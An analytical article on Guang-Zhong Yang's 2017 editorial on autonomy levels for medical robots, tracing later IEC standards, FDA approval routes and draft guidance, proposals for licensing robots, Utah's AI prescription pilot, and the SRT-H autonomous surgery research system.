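# Guang-Zhong Yang on regulation, liability and ethics as medical robots become more autonomous

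## The 2017 editorial and its case for early rules

Medical robots are machines that do physical work in the care of patients. Surgical robots are the best known, but others include powered prostheses, exoskeletons for rehabilitation and machines that deliver medicines around a hospital. The most successful is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console. Hospitals had installed almost 7,000 of these by 2022 (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*). Engineers have also been building robots that do parts of an operation, such as a row of stitches, without anyone operating the controls. Medical law developed on the assumption that a licensed person decides how to use a device. As robots take over some of these decisions, regulators, doctors and courts have to work out which rules are still suitable.

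Guang-Zhong Yang made an early attempt to set out the problem in 2017, when he directed the Hamlyn Centre for Robotic Surgery at Imperial College London and edited the journal *Science Robotics*. By 2022 he had moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University as dean of its Institute of Medical Robotics.

Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy in *Medical robotics*, a two-page editorial published on 15 March 2017. They argued that the regulatory questions would change from one level to the next. Most of Yang's eleven co-authors were engineers or computer scientists, some based in hospitals. James Drake headed neurosurgery at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, Eric Daimler was a Presidential Innovation Fellow at the White House, and James Cambias writes science fiction. None of the twelve listed a post in law or at a regulator.

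The editorial grew out of a Halcyon Dialogue, a meeting in Washington that the S&R Foundation organised with the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The editorial dates the meeting to 1 February 2016, but Halcyon's page gives 31 January 2017. People from regulatory agencies took part, according to *Rules needed to guide rapidly evolving field of medical robotics* (2017), a press release from Western University, the employer of co-author Rajni Patel.

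### The six levels

Yang and colleagues offered the scale as "one possible framework", to start a discussion. It runs from 0 to 5:

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. A surgical robot with motion scaling, which turns large hand movements into small instrument movements, still belongs here, because the output is the motion the surgeon wanted.
- Level 1, robot assistance. The human has continuous control and the robot gives some mechanical guidance. One example is the virtual fixture, a boundary in software that keeps an instrument out of places it should not go. A leg device that helps its wearer balance is another.
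- Level 2, task autonomy. The human starts a task and the robot carries it out. A surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, the robot sews it, and the surgeon watches and steps in if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot generates strategies for a task, and the human picks one or approves the robot's pick. The robot can then work without close oversight. The example is a powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention.
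- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, like a "robotic resident" operating under an attending surgeon.
- Level 5, full autonomy. No human is needed. A "robotic surgeon" performs an entire operation or, on a broad reading, every procedure that a general surgeon performs. In 2017 Yang and colleagues placed this in science fiction.

The criterion that separates one level from the next changes along the scale. Levels 1 and 2 differ in whether the human controls the robot continuously or through discrete commands. Level 3 depends on who draws up the plan, Level 4 on whether the robot's decisions are medical, and Level 5 on both the absence of a supervisor and the breadth of the robot's skill. Some examples fit their level loosely. The wearer of the Level 3 prosthesis, for instance, does not choose or approve a strategy. A remark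 near the end of the editorial links Levels 1 to 4 by describing a surgical robot at any of them as essentially doing what the physician commands, with more or less of the detail left to the machine.

The co-authors also seemed to disagree about how autonomous existing medical robots were. The editorial places some devices and procedures already at Level 3, but Patel told Western University that technology in use fell into the lowest two levels and that automated suturing, a Level 2 task, was still research. These statements can both be true if the editorial's claim is based on prostheses and Patel was thinking of surgical robots, though neither source states this.

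Nine years later, Sungyun Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) still used the editorial's scale to define autonomy in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*. They reported that no system had reached Level 5 and that several commercial systems worked at lower levels. The lead author is a different Yang, but two signatories of the editorial, Pierre Dupont and Nobuhiko Hata, were among the co-authors.

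Their own plans for the field fit a little awkwardly on a scale that ends with a robot that needs no human. They divided the removal of a clot from a brain artery, for example, into getting into the blood vessel, steering up to the aortic arch, steering on into the brain, and taking out the clot. They would automate the steering first, because it is hardest, and leave the entry to local staff, who can learn it with modest training. The robot would propose a plan for each step and a clinician would approve it. This is Level 3 on the editorial's scale, but a single number for the robot leaves out most of the arrangement. They saw little need to automate a whole procedure.

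### The argument for defining autonomy early

Yang and colleagues wrote that medical robots had no equivalent to the car industry's shared scale of automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), better known as J3016. A car's level under J3016 depends on how much of the driving task its system performs on a sustained basis. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs all of it. Momentary emergency braking does not count as driving automation because the driver's role stays the same. The scale Yang and colleagues proposed for medical robots has the same number of levels as J3016 and the same names for the top three: conditional, high and full.

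Yang and his coauthors warned that technology may advance faster than the regulatory, ethical and legal frameworks around it. They also expected the risk of a malfunction that hurts a patient to rise with autonomy, as human oversight shrinks and the robot does more of the perceiving, deciding and acting. In the press release, Patel said people should start asking these questions systematically "long before" smart autonomous robots reach everyday practice. Patel's own questions included how to quantify the skills a robot needs and what constraints to put on it.

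Yang and colleagues also argue that managing risk while the robots come into use is critical "to avoid backlash that would impede progress." Presumably they mean that if a carelessly introduced robot injures someone, the public or regulators may turn against all such machines, stalling good robots along with bad ones. They did not write out those steps, and none of their five references concerns a backlash against a medical technology or any other. The conjecture is reasonable, and it gives people who want the robots to succeed a motive for wanting rules, but it is weak evidence that rules must come early.

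They therefore concluded that a framework of general categories would be "an important first step". They were asking only for definitions on which others could later base rules.

They cautioned that the range of tasks, environments, technology and risk is "practically limitless" for medical robots, whereas cars face a fairly narrow range of situations. They named this variety as the key issue for the field. A Level 3 robot that helps someone at home and a Level 3 surgical robot may pose quite different technical problems and call for different regulation. They wanted general categories for tasks, environments, technology and risk, which their six-level autonomy scale doesn't provide by itself.

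Nagy and Haidegger later addressed part of the gap. They borrowed from a framework that a working group of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed for unmanned vehicles, and graded a surgical system on three scales. The first is a version of the six levels of autonomy. The second covers the surroundings, from 1 for a training model to 5 for a living body with all its movement. The third covers the task, with moving pegs on a practice board graded 1, suturing 4 and stopping acute bleeding 5. Two robots with equal autonomy can therefore get very different descriptions, as the caveat seemed to require.

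Yang and colleagues did not consider the obvious objection that categories defined before the machines exist may fit them badly. The history of J3016 offers some reassurance, because its vocabulary could be corrected. SAE International's ten-year retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes a document that began as common terminology for engineers and only later expanded to recognise the human roles in automated driving, though SAE is reviewing its own work there. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly published a new version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and by October 2025 they had marked that one for revision too.

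The editorial omits much that readers might expect from its title. Yang and colleagues did not use the word "liability" or settle who should pay when an autonomous robot injures a patient. In a single sentence on self-learning algorithms, they predicted that these would improve and give robots a larger role at the higher levels of autonomy, but they gave no method for certifying a system that learns. On ethics, they mainly asked whether people should trust fully autonomous robots that outperform humans, and they left the question unanswered. They discussed the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, and suggested a licence for robotic surgeons. They did not ask any standards body by name to write the definitions they wanted, calling instead for an "orchestrated effort from all stakeholders".

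### Yang's attitude to regulation

Yang and colleagues also did not say in 2017 whether they wanted fewer rules or the same rules sooner. Their editorial opens with the "barriers" that regulation, ethics and law impose on medical robots, and later describes the cost and delay of FDA approval as a possible obstacle for start-ups. But they also wanted risk to be managed carefully as the robots came into use.

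Yang's later work does little to settle how more autonomous medical robots should be regulated. Troccaz, Dagnino and Yang (2019), in *Frontiers of Medical Robotics*, reviewed how robots for minimally invasive procedures had evolved and compared the main platforms. The abstract mentions an outlook on making robots lighter, easier to use and more intelligent, but no proposal about regulation or levels of autonomy. In an interview with Li (2022), in *Tri-Co Robots for the future*, Yang repeated the editorial's argument in nearly the same words. He argued that as robots become more autonomous, people must address the regulatory, ethical and legal barriers and the context in which robots work, and do it "not too late", but he added no mechanism for doing so.

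### Standards for autonomy in medical devices

About two months after Yang and colleagues wrote that medical robots had no defined levels of autonomy, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, published a definition. It appeared on 21 May in *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), numbered IEC/TR 60601-4-1. SurgRob's blog post *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017), written the week the editorial appeared, already described the editorial's six levels as "very much in line" with the IEC report. ISO had added the term "degree of autonomy" to its robot vocabulary in 1994, as Nagy and Haidegger recount, but no one defined it properly until the IEC report.

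Unlike the editorial, the IEC report divides the control of a device into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and executing it. It then describes how far a person or the machine performs each. Applying this scheme to the editorial's examples makes some of the steps between levels clearer. In Level 2 suturing, the surgeon decides where the stitches go, so generating and selecting options stay largely human, while the robot executes and the surgeon monitors. At Level 3, the robot generates the options and the human still selects one. At Level 5, the machine performs all four functions. The report offers three methods for turning such a description into a grade (descriptive, binary and weighted), so it does not provide a single official scale.

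The report also covers devices other than robots. Its worked examples include an exoskeleton, a robot that reshapes bone, a radiotherapy machine and the automated external defibrillator, which analyses a heart rhythm before a shock. It also includes practical guidance that a two-page editorial had no room for: manufacturers should consider whether the operator of a more autonomous device understands what is happening, can react in time and would notice if the device made an error. Levels 2 to 4 all depend on a supervising human who can do those things. The report is meant to help manufacturers with risk management and usability, and it sets no requirements of its own.

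The IEC registered a project to replace the technical report on 1 April 2026, as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), part 4-1, and a working group has prepared a draft. The new title uses "level of autonomy" instead of "degree", and the scope now covers medical software as well as equipment. The project's stated purpose, in the proposal IEC's *PNW TS 62A-1712 ED1*, is to follow new administrative rules that require technical reports of this kind to become technical specifications. The change of wording is therefore not good evidence of the editorial's influence.

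Surgical robots have their own safety standard, IEC 80601-2-77. Chinzei (2019) introduced it as a set of requirements for "robotically assisted surgical equipment", a term that covers many mechanical designs and control methods. A new draft, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), part 2-77, was open for public comment until 28 August 2026.

The rest of the timetable is slow. In an April 2026 plan, the IEC (2026) committee on medical equipment counted autonomy and artificial intelligence among the fast-growing parts of its field. It expected its first documents on the safety and effectiveness of AI-supported medical equipment during 2026, a second edition of its medical software standard in 2028, and a fourth edition of the basic safety standard for all medical electrical equipment in 2030. Regulators recognise only about a third of the committee's standards as relevant to putting a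 device on the market. The committee noted that manufacturers and legislators decide whether to apply any of its standards in a particular case.

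## How the FDA approves surgical robots, and whether autonomy should change the route

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a surgical robot in the United States, and how much evidence it must provide depends on the route the device takes. The route depends on the device's risk class, which is Class I (low), Class II (moderate) or Class III (high), and on whether a similar device is already on the market. A robot's autonomy may affect its risk class or whether the FDA considers it similar to an existing device, but no level of autonomy determines the route by itself.

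### The three routes

Most devices that need a review go through 510(k) clearance. The company chooses a predicate, an earlier device with the same intended use, and shows that its own device is substantially equivalent. Laboratory tests are often enough, though the FDA can ask for clinical data. Once the FDA clears the device, other companies can use it as a predicate. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 products this way and approved only 15 original PMA applications, according to *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010).

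A new kind of device has no predicate, so US law puts it in Class III by default, even if it is fairly harmless. Through the De Novo route, the company can ask the FDA to judge the device's risk directly. If the FDA agrees that the risk is low or moderate, it places the device in Class I or II and allows its sale. The device can then serve as a predicate, so the next company with a similar product can use 510(k).

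PMA is for devices that stay in Class III. These support or sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury. *Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device for the U.S. Market* (Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries, 2019) gives pacemakers, breast implants and dialysis machines as examples. The company has to show that its own device is safe and effective, even if it resembles an existing one. After bench and animal tests, it applies for an investigational device exemption, which lets it try the device on people. It runs a small feasibility study and then a larger pivotal study (42 and 565 patients on average in the paper's data). It submits the PMA application after these studies, and the FDA may require more studies after approval.

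The FDA cleared the first surgical robot, AESOP, in 1993 as a Class II device by 510(k). AESOP positioned the surgeon's endoscope. According to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), that clearance set the precedent, and the FDA still treats surgical robots as Class II.

### What a stricter route would cost

In a 2017 editorial, Yang and colleagues described 510(k) as the route for robots and suggested that the FDA might put some future ones in Class III, which would mean PMA. They warned that the cost and delay could hold back innovation and competition, especially from start-ups. They didn't recommend the change or say what level of autonomy would trigger it. Johnson, in a post for a Syracuse University law journal, credits Yang with a scheme in which rules get stricter with each level of autonomy, but the editorial contains no such scheme.

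The editorial also leaves out De Novo, which is a cheaper route than PMA for a new kind of robot with moderate risk. A reader could easily conclude that a robot too new for 510(k) must go through PMA.

To show how much the route matters, Yang and colleagues cited "a 2014 survey" in their editorial. It found that bringing a device to market took an average of $31 million and 10 months by 510(k), and $94 million and 54 months by PMA. The survey is the report that Makower and colleagues published in November 2010. The editorial's reference list has the right year but names the Advanced Medical Technology Association as publisher, whereas the report's supporters were the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, the National Venture Capital Association and several state industry groups.

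The report was advocacy as well as research. Makower and colleagues argued that the FDA was driving innovation abroad, and Makower himself ran a device-development company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. The associations passed the questionnaire to their members, and 204 companies answered, with a median of 33 employees. Makower and colleagues conceded that firms with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, though some firms told them they were not taking part for fear of retribution from the FDA. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but did not assess the method.

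The times need more care than the costs, because the survey and the FDA started the clock at different points.

| Average time in months | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's own figures for 2009, from filing to decision | about 3 | about 9 |
| Companies' answers, from first filing | 10 | not given |
| Companies' answers, from first communication with the FDA | 31 | 54 |
| Companies' answers, from first communication with European authorities | 7 | 11 |

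Yang and colleagues compare 10 months for a 510(k) with 54 months for PMA, but the two figures have different starting points. The 10 months begin when the company files its application, while the 54 begin when it first contacts the FDA, which can be years earlier. Measured from first contact, a 510(k) took 31 months for companies that had talked to the FDA about a clinical study before filing. PMA took about 1.7 times as long as that, compared with 5.4 times using the 10-month figure.

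The smaller ratio is also uncertain, because only 15 companies supplied the 31-month figure and the 54-month figure includes some reviews that were still going on when the companies answered. It is still probably the fairer comparison for an autonomous robot, since a robot that makes more of its own decisions is likely to need a clinical study on any route. Makower and colleagues distrusted the FDA's shorter figures, objecting that the FDA counted only the time a file was open and so missed much of what a company goes through.

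Companies attributed $24 million of the $31 million, and $75 million of the $94 million, to stages that depended on the FDA or related to it. Sertkaya and colleagues break the $94 million down into roughly 30% for work before human testing, 50% for clinical studies and 20% for getting approval. The $75 million must therefore include, besides paperwork, a good deal of the cost of the trials, some of which a careful company would run anyway.

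A more basic difficulty is that the two averages describe different devices. An implant that keeps someone alive is likely to cost more to develop than a moderate-risk instrument, whichever route its maker takes. Makower and colleagues also thought that their 510(k) respondents were mostly working on new technology that needed clinical data, so $31 million is high for an ordinary 510(k) device. No respondent took the same device through both routes, so the survey doesn't measure how much PMA would add to the cost of, say, a suturing robot.

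Sertkaya and colleagues made a newer estimate for PMA devices, using trial registries, FDA records, commercial data on trial costs and the opinions of nine device experts. They put direct spending up to approval at about $54 million in 2018 dollars. The survey's $94 million is $119 million in the same dollars. They estimated about $31 million for the pivotal study and only $1.9 million for the FDA review phase, but they left out a company's running costs during the review, which a start-up with one product has to pay while it waits. Their estimate rises to $522 million when they add the cost of failed projects and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, but that figure can't be compared with the survey's $94 million, which includes neither.

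They gave no figure for 510(k), so the ratio can't be updated. But their pivotal studies took 57 months on average, longer than the whole PMA process took in the survey, which suggests that trials account for much of the burden. If a robot needs a large trial under any route, avoiding PMA saves its maker less than the editorial's figures imply. PMA would be a serious obstacle for a robot that could otherwise get through on laboratory tests, and in that case the editorial's worry about start-ups is reasonable.

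### The routes robots have taken so far

Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo databases from January 2015 to December 2023, along with a public register of device identifiers, for surgical robots the agency had authorized. One researcher screened 37,981 records and grouped the documents by robot. The team then graded the resulting 49 robots on its own adaptation of the editorial's scale.

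They put 42 robots at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Forty-four of the 49 had come through 510(k) and five through De Novo. None had come through PMA, partly because they set out to study Class II robots and did not search the PMA database. They also excluded radiotherapy robots and others that work without an incision.

The Level 1 total also needs converting to Yang and colleagues' scale. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot, so they count a robot like da Vinci, which only follows the surgeon's hands, as Level 1. Yang and colleagues would put it at Level 0.

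The FDA cleared all three Level 3 robots through 510(k). TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip replacements, iSR'obot Mona Lisa guides prostate biopsies, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant. Each robot's software proposes a plan for the individual patient, and the surgeon approves or changes it. Their first clearances date from 2011 and 2015, before the editorial. But Lee and colleagues grouped older versions of a robot with the newest one, so the version the FDA first cleared may have been less autonomous than the one they graded.

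Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data in the records: all three at Level 3, three of the four at Level 2 and 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The more autonomous robots more often had such data, even though no rule required it. But only seven robots were above Level 1, so this is weak evidence of a pattern, and the counts don't show whether the FDA asked for the data or the companies volunteered it.

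Since then, the prominent authorisations have gone to more robots that surgeons operate themselves. The FDA cleared Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus in late 2025 (Alexander, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, 2025). In July 2026 it authorised Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, which is built into the operating table, for several kinds of general surgery (BNN Bloomberg, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). Ottava went through De Novo even though a surgeon operates it from a console, while a robot that mills bone by itself had needed only a 510(k). This suggests that the FDA does not sort robots by autonomy.

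### Should more autonomy mean a stricter review?

The best-known argument for using autonomy as a trigger is predicate creep. A 510(k) applicant compares its device with a predicate, which the FDA may have cleared by comparison with an even older device. Suppose one robot holds a camera, the next moves the camera when told to, and a third decides where to point it. Each step may look small, but the third robot does something that the first one's reviewers never considered. Lee and colleagues warn that this can bring complex devices into use quite suddenly. They cite Lefkovich and Rothenberg's 2023 case study of one surgical robot, but they don't report how often predicate creep occurred among the 49 robots they studied. They also ask whether a robot without machine learning should be allowed to serve as a predicate for one that has it.

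Makower and colleagues defended the existing system in general terms, citing a study in which 99.6% of the devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2004 to 2009 had never had a Class I recall, the most serious kind. This is reassuring about devices overall, but it is very weak evidence about robots that plan their own work, which made up a tiny share of those devices, if any.

I find a different argument from Lee and colleagues more persuasive than creep.

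510(k) reviewers can accept today's Level 2 and Level 3 robots partly because a surgeon reviews the plan and decides whether the robot may carry it out. As a robot makes more of the decisions, this safeguard weakens, and comparing the robot with an older one whose surgeon made those decisions becomes less informative. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, conclude that more autonomous robots should potentially go into Class III.

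Autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm a device can do. Breast implants have no autonomy, yet they need PMA. A robot that harvests hair follicles is at Level 3, but its mistakes are presumably less dangerous than those of a surgeon-operated robot working next to a major artery. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific" and that levels of autonomy don't capture all of it.

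Graders also disagree about real robots. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, following a map that the surgeon completes beforehand. Lee and colleagues put it at Level 2. Khanna and colleagues use the same scale and repeat the count of three robots at Level 3, but give AquaBeam as an example of that level. Khanna and colleagues seem to have asked whether the robot carries out the procedure without direct control, while Lee and colleagues asked whether it draws up the plan.

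Published gradings of bone-milling robots also differ, between Level 3 and Level 4. Lee and colleagues graded TSolution One at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place autonomous bone milling at Level 4 on their six-level scale because the machine cuts while the surgeon supervises. They also place laser eye surgery at Level 4, and describe pacemakers as Level 5 "in all but name" because a pacemaker senses and acts for years with no clinician involved.

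Some of this comes from the definitions. In the editorial, a robot that chooses a single plan and waits for the surgeon to approve it is at Level 3. Lee and colleagues' wording puts a robot that selects the best plan and acts on the surgeon's approval at Level 4. A rule requiring PMA from Level 4 upwards could therefore cost a company tens of millions of dollars or nothing, depending on whose definition the FDA adopted. It would also give companies a good reason to describe their robots as less autonomous than they are.

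Lee and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the levels, helping to define substantial equivalence. Under one version, a robot that takes over a decision from the surgeon couldn't rely on a predicate that left that decision to the surgeon. Its maker would have to use De Novo if the risk was moderate and PMA if it was high. This would address predicate creep when decisions pass from surgeon to robot, without holding a hair-transplant robot to the same requirements as a pacemaker. Reviewers would still need to agree on what the robot decides, but that is easier than agreeing on which of six levels it belongs to.

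### The FDA's proposals in 2026

The FDA has started to address autonomy, so far mostly by asking questions. On 24 September 2026, the date given in its device news list, *CDRH New* (2026), it released draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. The 50-page draft covers topics including delays between the surgeon's movement and the robot's, control of the instruments, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026).

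According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by an insurer of device companies, the FDA's draft applies to teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous systems and those that a surgeon operates from outside the room, though the FDA notes that some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot that sews by itself while a surgeon watches is both supervised and, for that task, autonomous. The FDA will need a definition to decide whether the draft covers such a robot. Yang and colleagues had asked for definitions nine years earlier.

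Industry and patient groups have concentrated on other parts of the draft. They asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the document with its other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA has included guidance on surgical robots among its priorities for fiscal year 2027, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

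The FDA addressed autonomous systems separately, at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. It invited manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss how to weigh the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate from a distance, according to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026). The agenda also included terminology and future policies for robots still in development. By then the FDA had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

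An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 also touches on autonomy, although its subject is medical devices that use generative AI, not robots as such. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on assessing a device's risk and on agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA (2026) took comments on it until 19 October.

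## Certifying a robot that makes medical decisions and keeps learning

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot, but not who may operate on a patient. Yang and colleagues argued in their editorial that a robot at Level 5 autonomy, and possibly at Level 4, would be practising medicine as well as being a medical device. They suggested that the FDA could certify the safety of the design while "the medical establishment" licensed or certified the robot, as it does human surgeons.

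They presumably hesitated over Level 4 because a qualified doctor supervises the robot at that level. But their comparison with a resident suggests that a supervised robot can still be practising medicine, since residents also practise under supervision and many US states issue them a training licence.

### Who would license the robot

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors, and specialty boards, such as the American Board of Surgery, certify them. Hospitals then decide which procedures each surgeon may perform there. Medical societies publish guidelines and run courses, but they can't license anyone. Yang and colleagues therefore weren't quite right to write that medical practice is left to "the medical societies", a claim Lee and colleagues repeated in 2024.

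The correction makes the proposal harder to carry out. A state board has authority only within its state, so a company with one FDA authorisation might still need permission from dozens of boards, each with its own examination. States would probably also have to change their laws, which are written for applicants who went to medical school.

The Cato Institute (2026) objected to central control of surgical AI, whether by agencies or professional bodies, arguing that it tends to slow innovation, protect established firms and blur responsibility. The institute would start from the patient's freedom to accept or decline the technology. But patients can't choose sensibly without reliable information about how a robot performs, and someone has to produce and check that information.

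### What an examination would show

Examiners can test a surgeon on a small sample of cases because a person who handles those well can usually handle related ones. A robot's successes are weaker evidence that it can handle related cases, since it might sew perfectly a hundred times and then fail because the lighting changed or an artery ran in an unusual place. A robot would therefore need a much longer examination than a person could take, but it can complete thousands of simulated operations and repeat the same case with small variations.

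A licence also gives a board power over its holder, because a doctor who might lose a career has a reason to be careful. A robot has no career, so the threat could only influence the manufacturer or the hospital. Suspending the robot's licence would work much like a product recall.

It's also unclear whether the licence would cover the software or each robot. A thousand robots running the same software share its skills and faults, so it would make sense to license the software once. A suspension would then stop all thousand robots at once, including those in hospitals that depend on them. Cameras and arms differ between machines, so each hospital would still have to check its own robots.

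Software updates are harder to deal with because retraining a neural network can make it worse at tasks it used to do well. Surgeons rarely lose old skills when they learn a new technique, so boards do not re-examine them each time. A robot's licence, however, would have to name a software version, and the board would need a rule for deciding which updates require another examination.

Hospital privileges may be a better model than a general licence. A hospital could allow a robot to perform named procedures, supervise its first cases closely and review its results regularly. This would keep the editorial's useful distinction between a safe design and competent practice, without assuming that a robot that passes one test is competent at surgery in general.

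### Letting AI prescribe drugs

Lawmakers and officials have started to consider AI as a practitioner for prescribing drugs, but not for surgery. In January 2025 a member of the US House introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. This division of labour is close to the one Yang and colleagues proposed. The bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*.

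Utah has gone further in practice, though it did not issue a licence. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which an AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The trial covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI may not handle controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment.

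The trial has three phases. Doctors review every recommendation in the first, the company checks 10% of cases in the second, and it samples cases at random in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months' results, which all come from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97% if a second doctor's agreement also counts. But a second doctor reviewed only renewals the first had not approved, so that step could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

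The Utah Medical Licensing Board, the body closest to the editorial's "medical establishment", wasn't part of the original arrangement. It said it learned of the trial only after the system went live, and in April it called for immediate suspension. The state's AI office defended the safeguards and later set up a joint working group with the board.

In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a doctor, and the doctors judged 31% of those referrals too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. After such a change, the 91% would apply only to an earlier version of the system, and the same problem arises with any medical robot that learns.

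### Why a fixed approval suits a learning system badly

When the FDA authorises a device, it relies on tests of a particular design. With a locked system, the company trains it, fixes its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and sells it, so the design stays the same. An adaptive system keeps changing, so the version in use gradually becomes less like the one that was tested. Yang and colleagues did not discuss this problem.

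Most companies lock their software to avoid having to certify a system that keeps learning. Granados and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, report that the vast majority of AI software with FDA approval has locked parameters and needs another review if they change. But a locked system can still get worse if its patients come to differ from those in its training data or the hospital changes its practices, a problem engineers call performance drift.

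Surgical robots have so far used machine learning mostly for modest jobs. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose FDA records mentioned it, for purposes such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Companies advertised AI or machine learning in three more robots whose public FDA summaries did not mention it. One was the hair-transplant robot ARTAS iX, which was marketed as a robot that "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement." Lee and colleagues did not investigate the discrepancy. The claim may be only sales language, but a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the robot will change after purchase.

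### The predetermined change control plan

The FDA's main way of regulating devices that keep changing is the predetermined change control plan. In its original application (a 510(k), De Novo or PMA), a company describes the changes it expects to make to the device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the company can make those changes later without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

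A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists what may change. The changes have to be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will gather data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes pass criteria that the company fixes in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

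If an update fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan. If a change falls outside the plan, the usual rules apply and the company may need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding this. US law also stops these plans from adding to predicate creep by letting other companies use only the originally authorised version as a predicate, not one changed under a plan.

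At least one surgical robot, Moon Surgical's Maestro, has a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA cleared in 2025. Maestro's ScoPilot software moves the surgeon's camera.

The plan works best for a company that retrains its software occasionally, tests the new version and sends it to every customer. It is much less suited to a robot that learns from every operation, because automatic tests would have to be good enough to approve a new version before the next one. The company also has to foresee the changes it will want to make.

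Drift is a separate gap because a locked robot can get worse even when there are no software changes for a plan to control. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues argue that current rules give too little direction on detecting and responding to drift. They also point out that a system can pass technical tests without improving patients' outcomes, so a plan with the wrong pass criteria could allow a series of useless updates. Continuous learning and the definition of an acceptable plan are still under discussion, and both were on the agenda of the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Regulatory Session* (2026).

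### A worked example: SRT-H

SRT-H is a research system that learned part of a gallbladder removal by copying people. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on pig gallbladders outside the body, using a version of the da Vinci robot. The system had to clip and cut two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The task has 17 steps, including three clips and one cut for each tube.

The system has two neural networks. Every three seconds, the first uses recent endoscope images to select an instruction in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If something has gone wrong, it selects a correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

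Kim and colleagues included corrections in the training data because errors add up over a long task. If each of 17 steps independently succeeded 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from a failure, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time. The people recording the data therefore deliberately put the robot into bad positions and showed it how to get out of them. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset, which has about 13,000 ordinary demonstrations and 5,000 recoveries from 34 pig gallbladders.

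SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, but nobody corrected its movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the first network chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but picked the right kind of correction only 70% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

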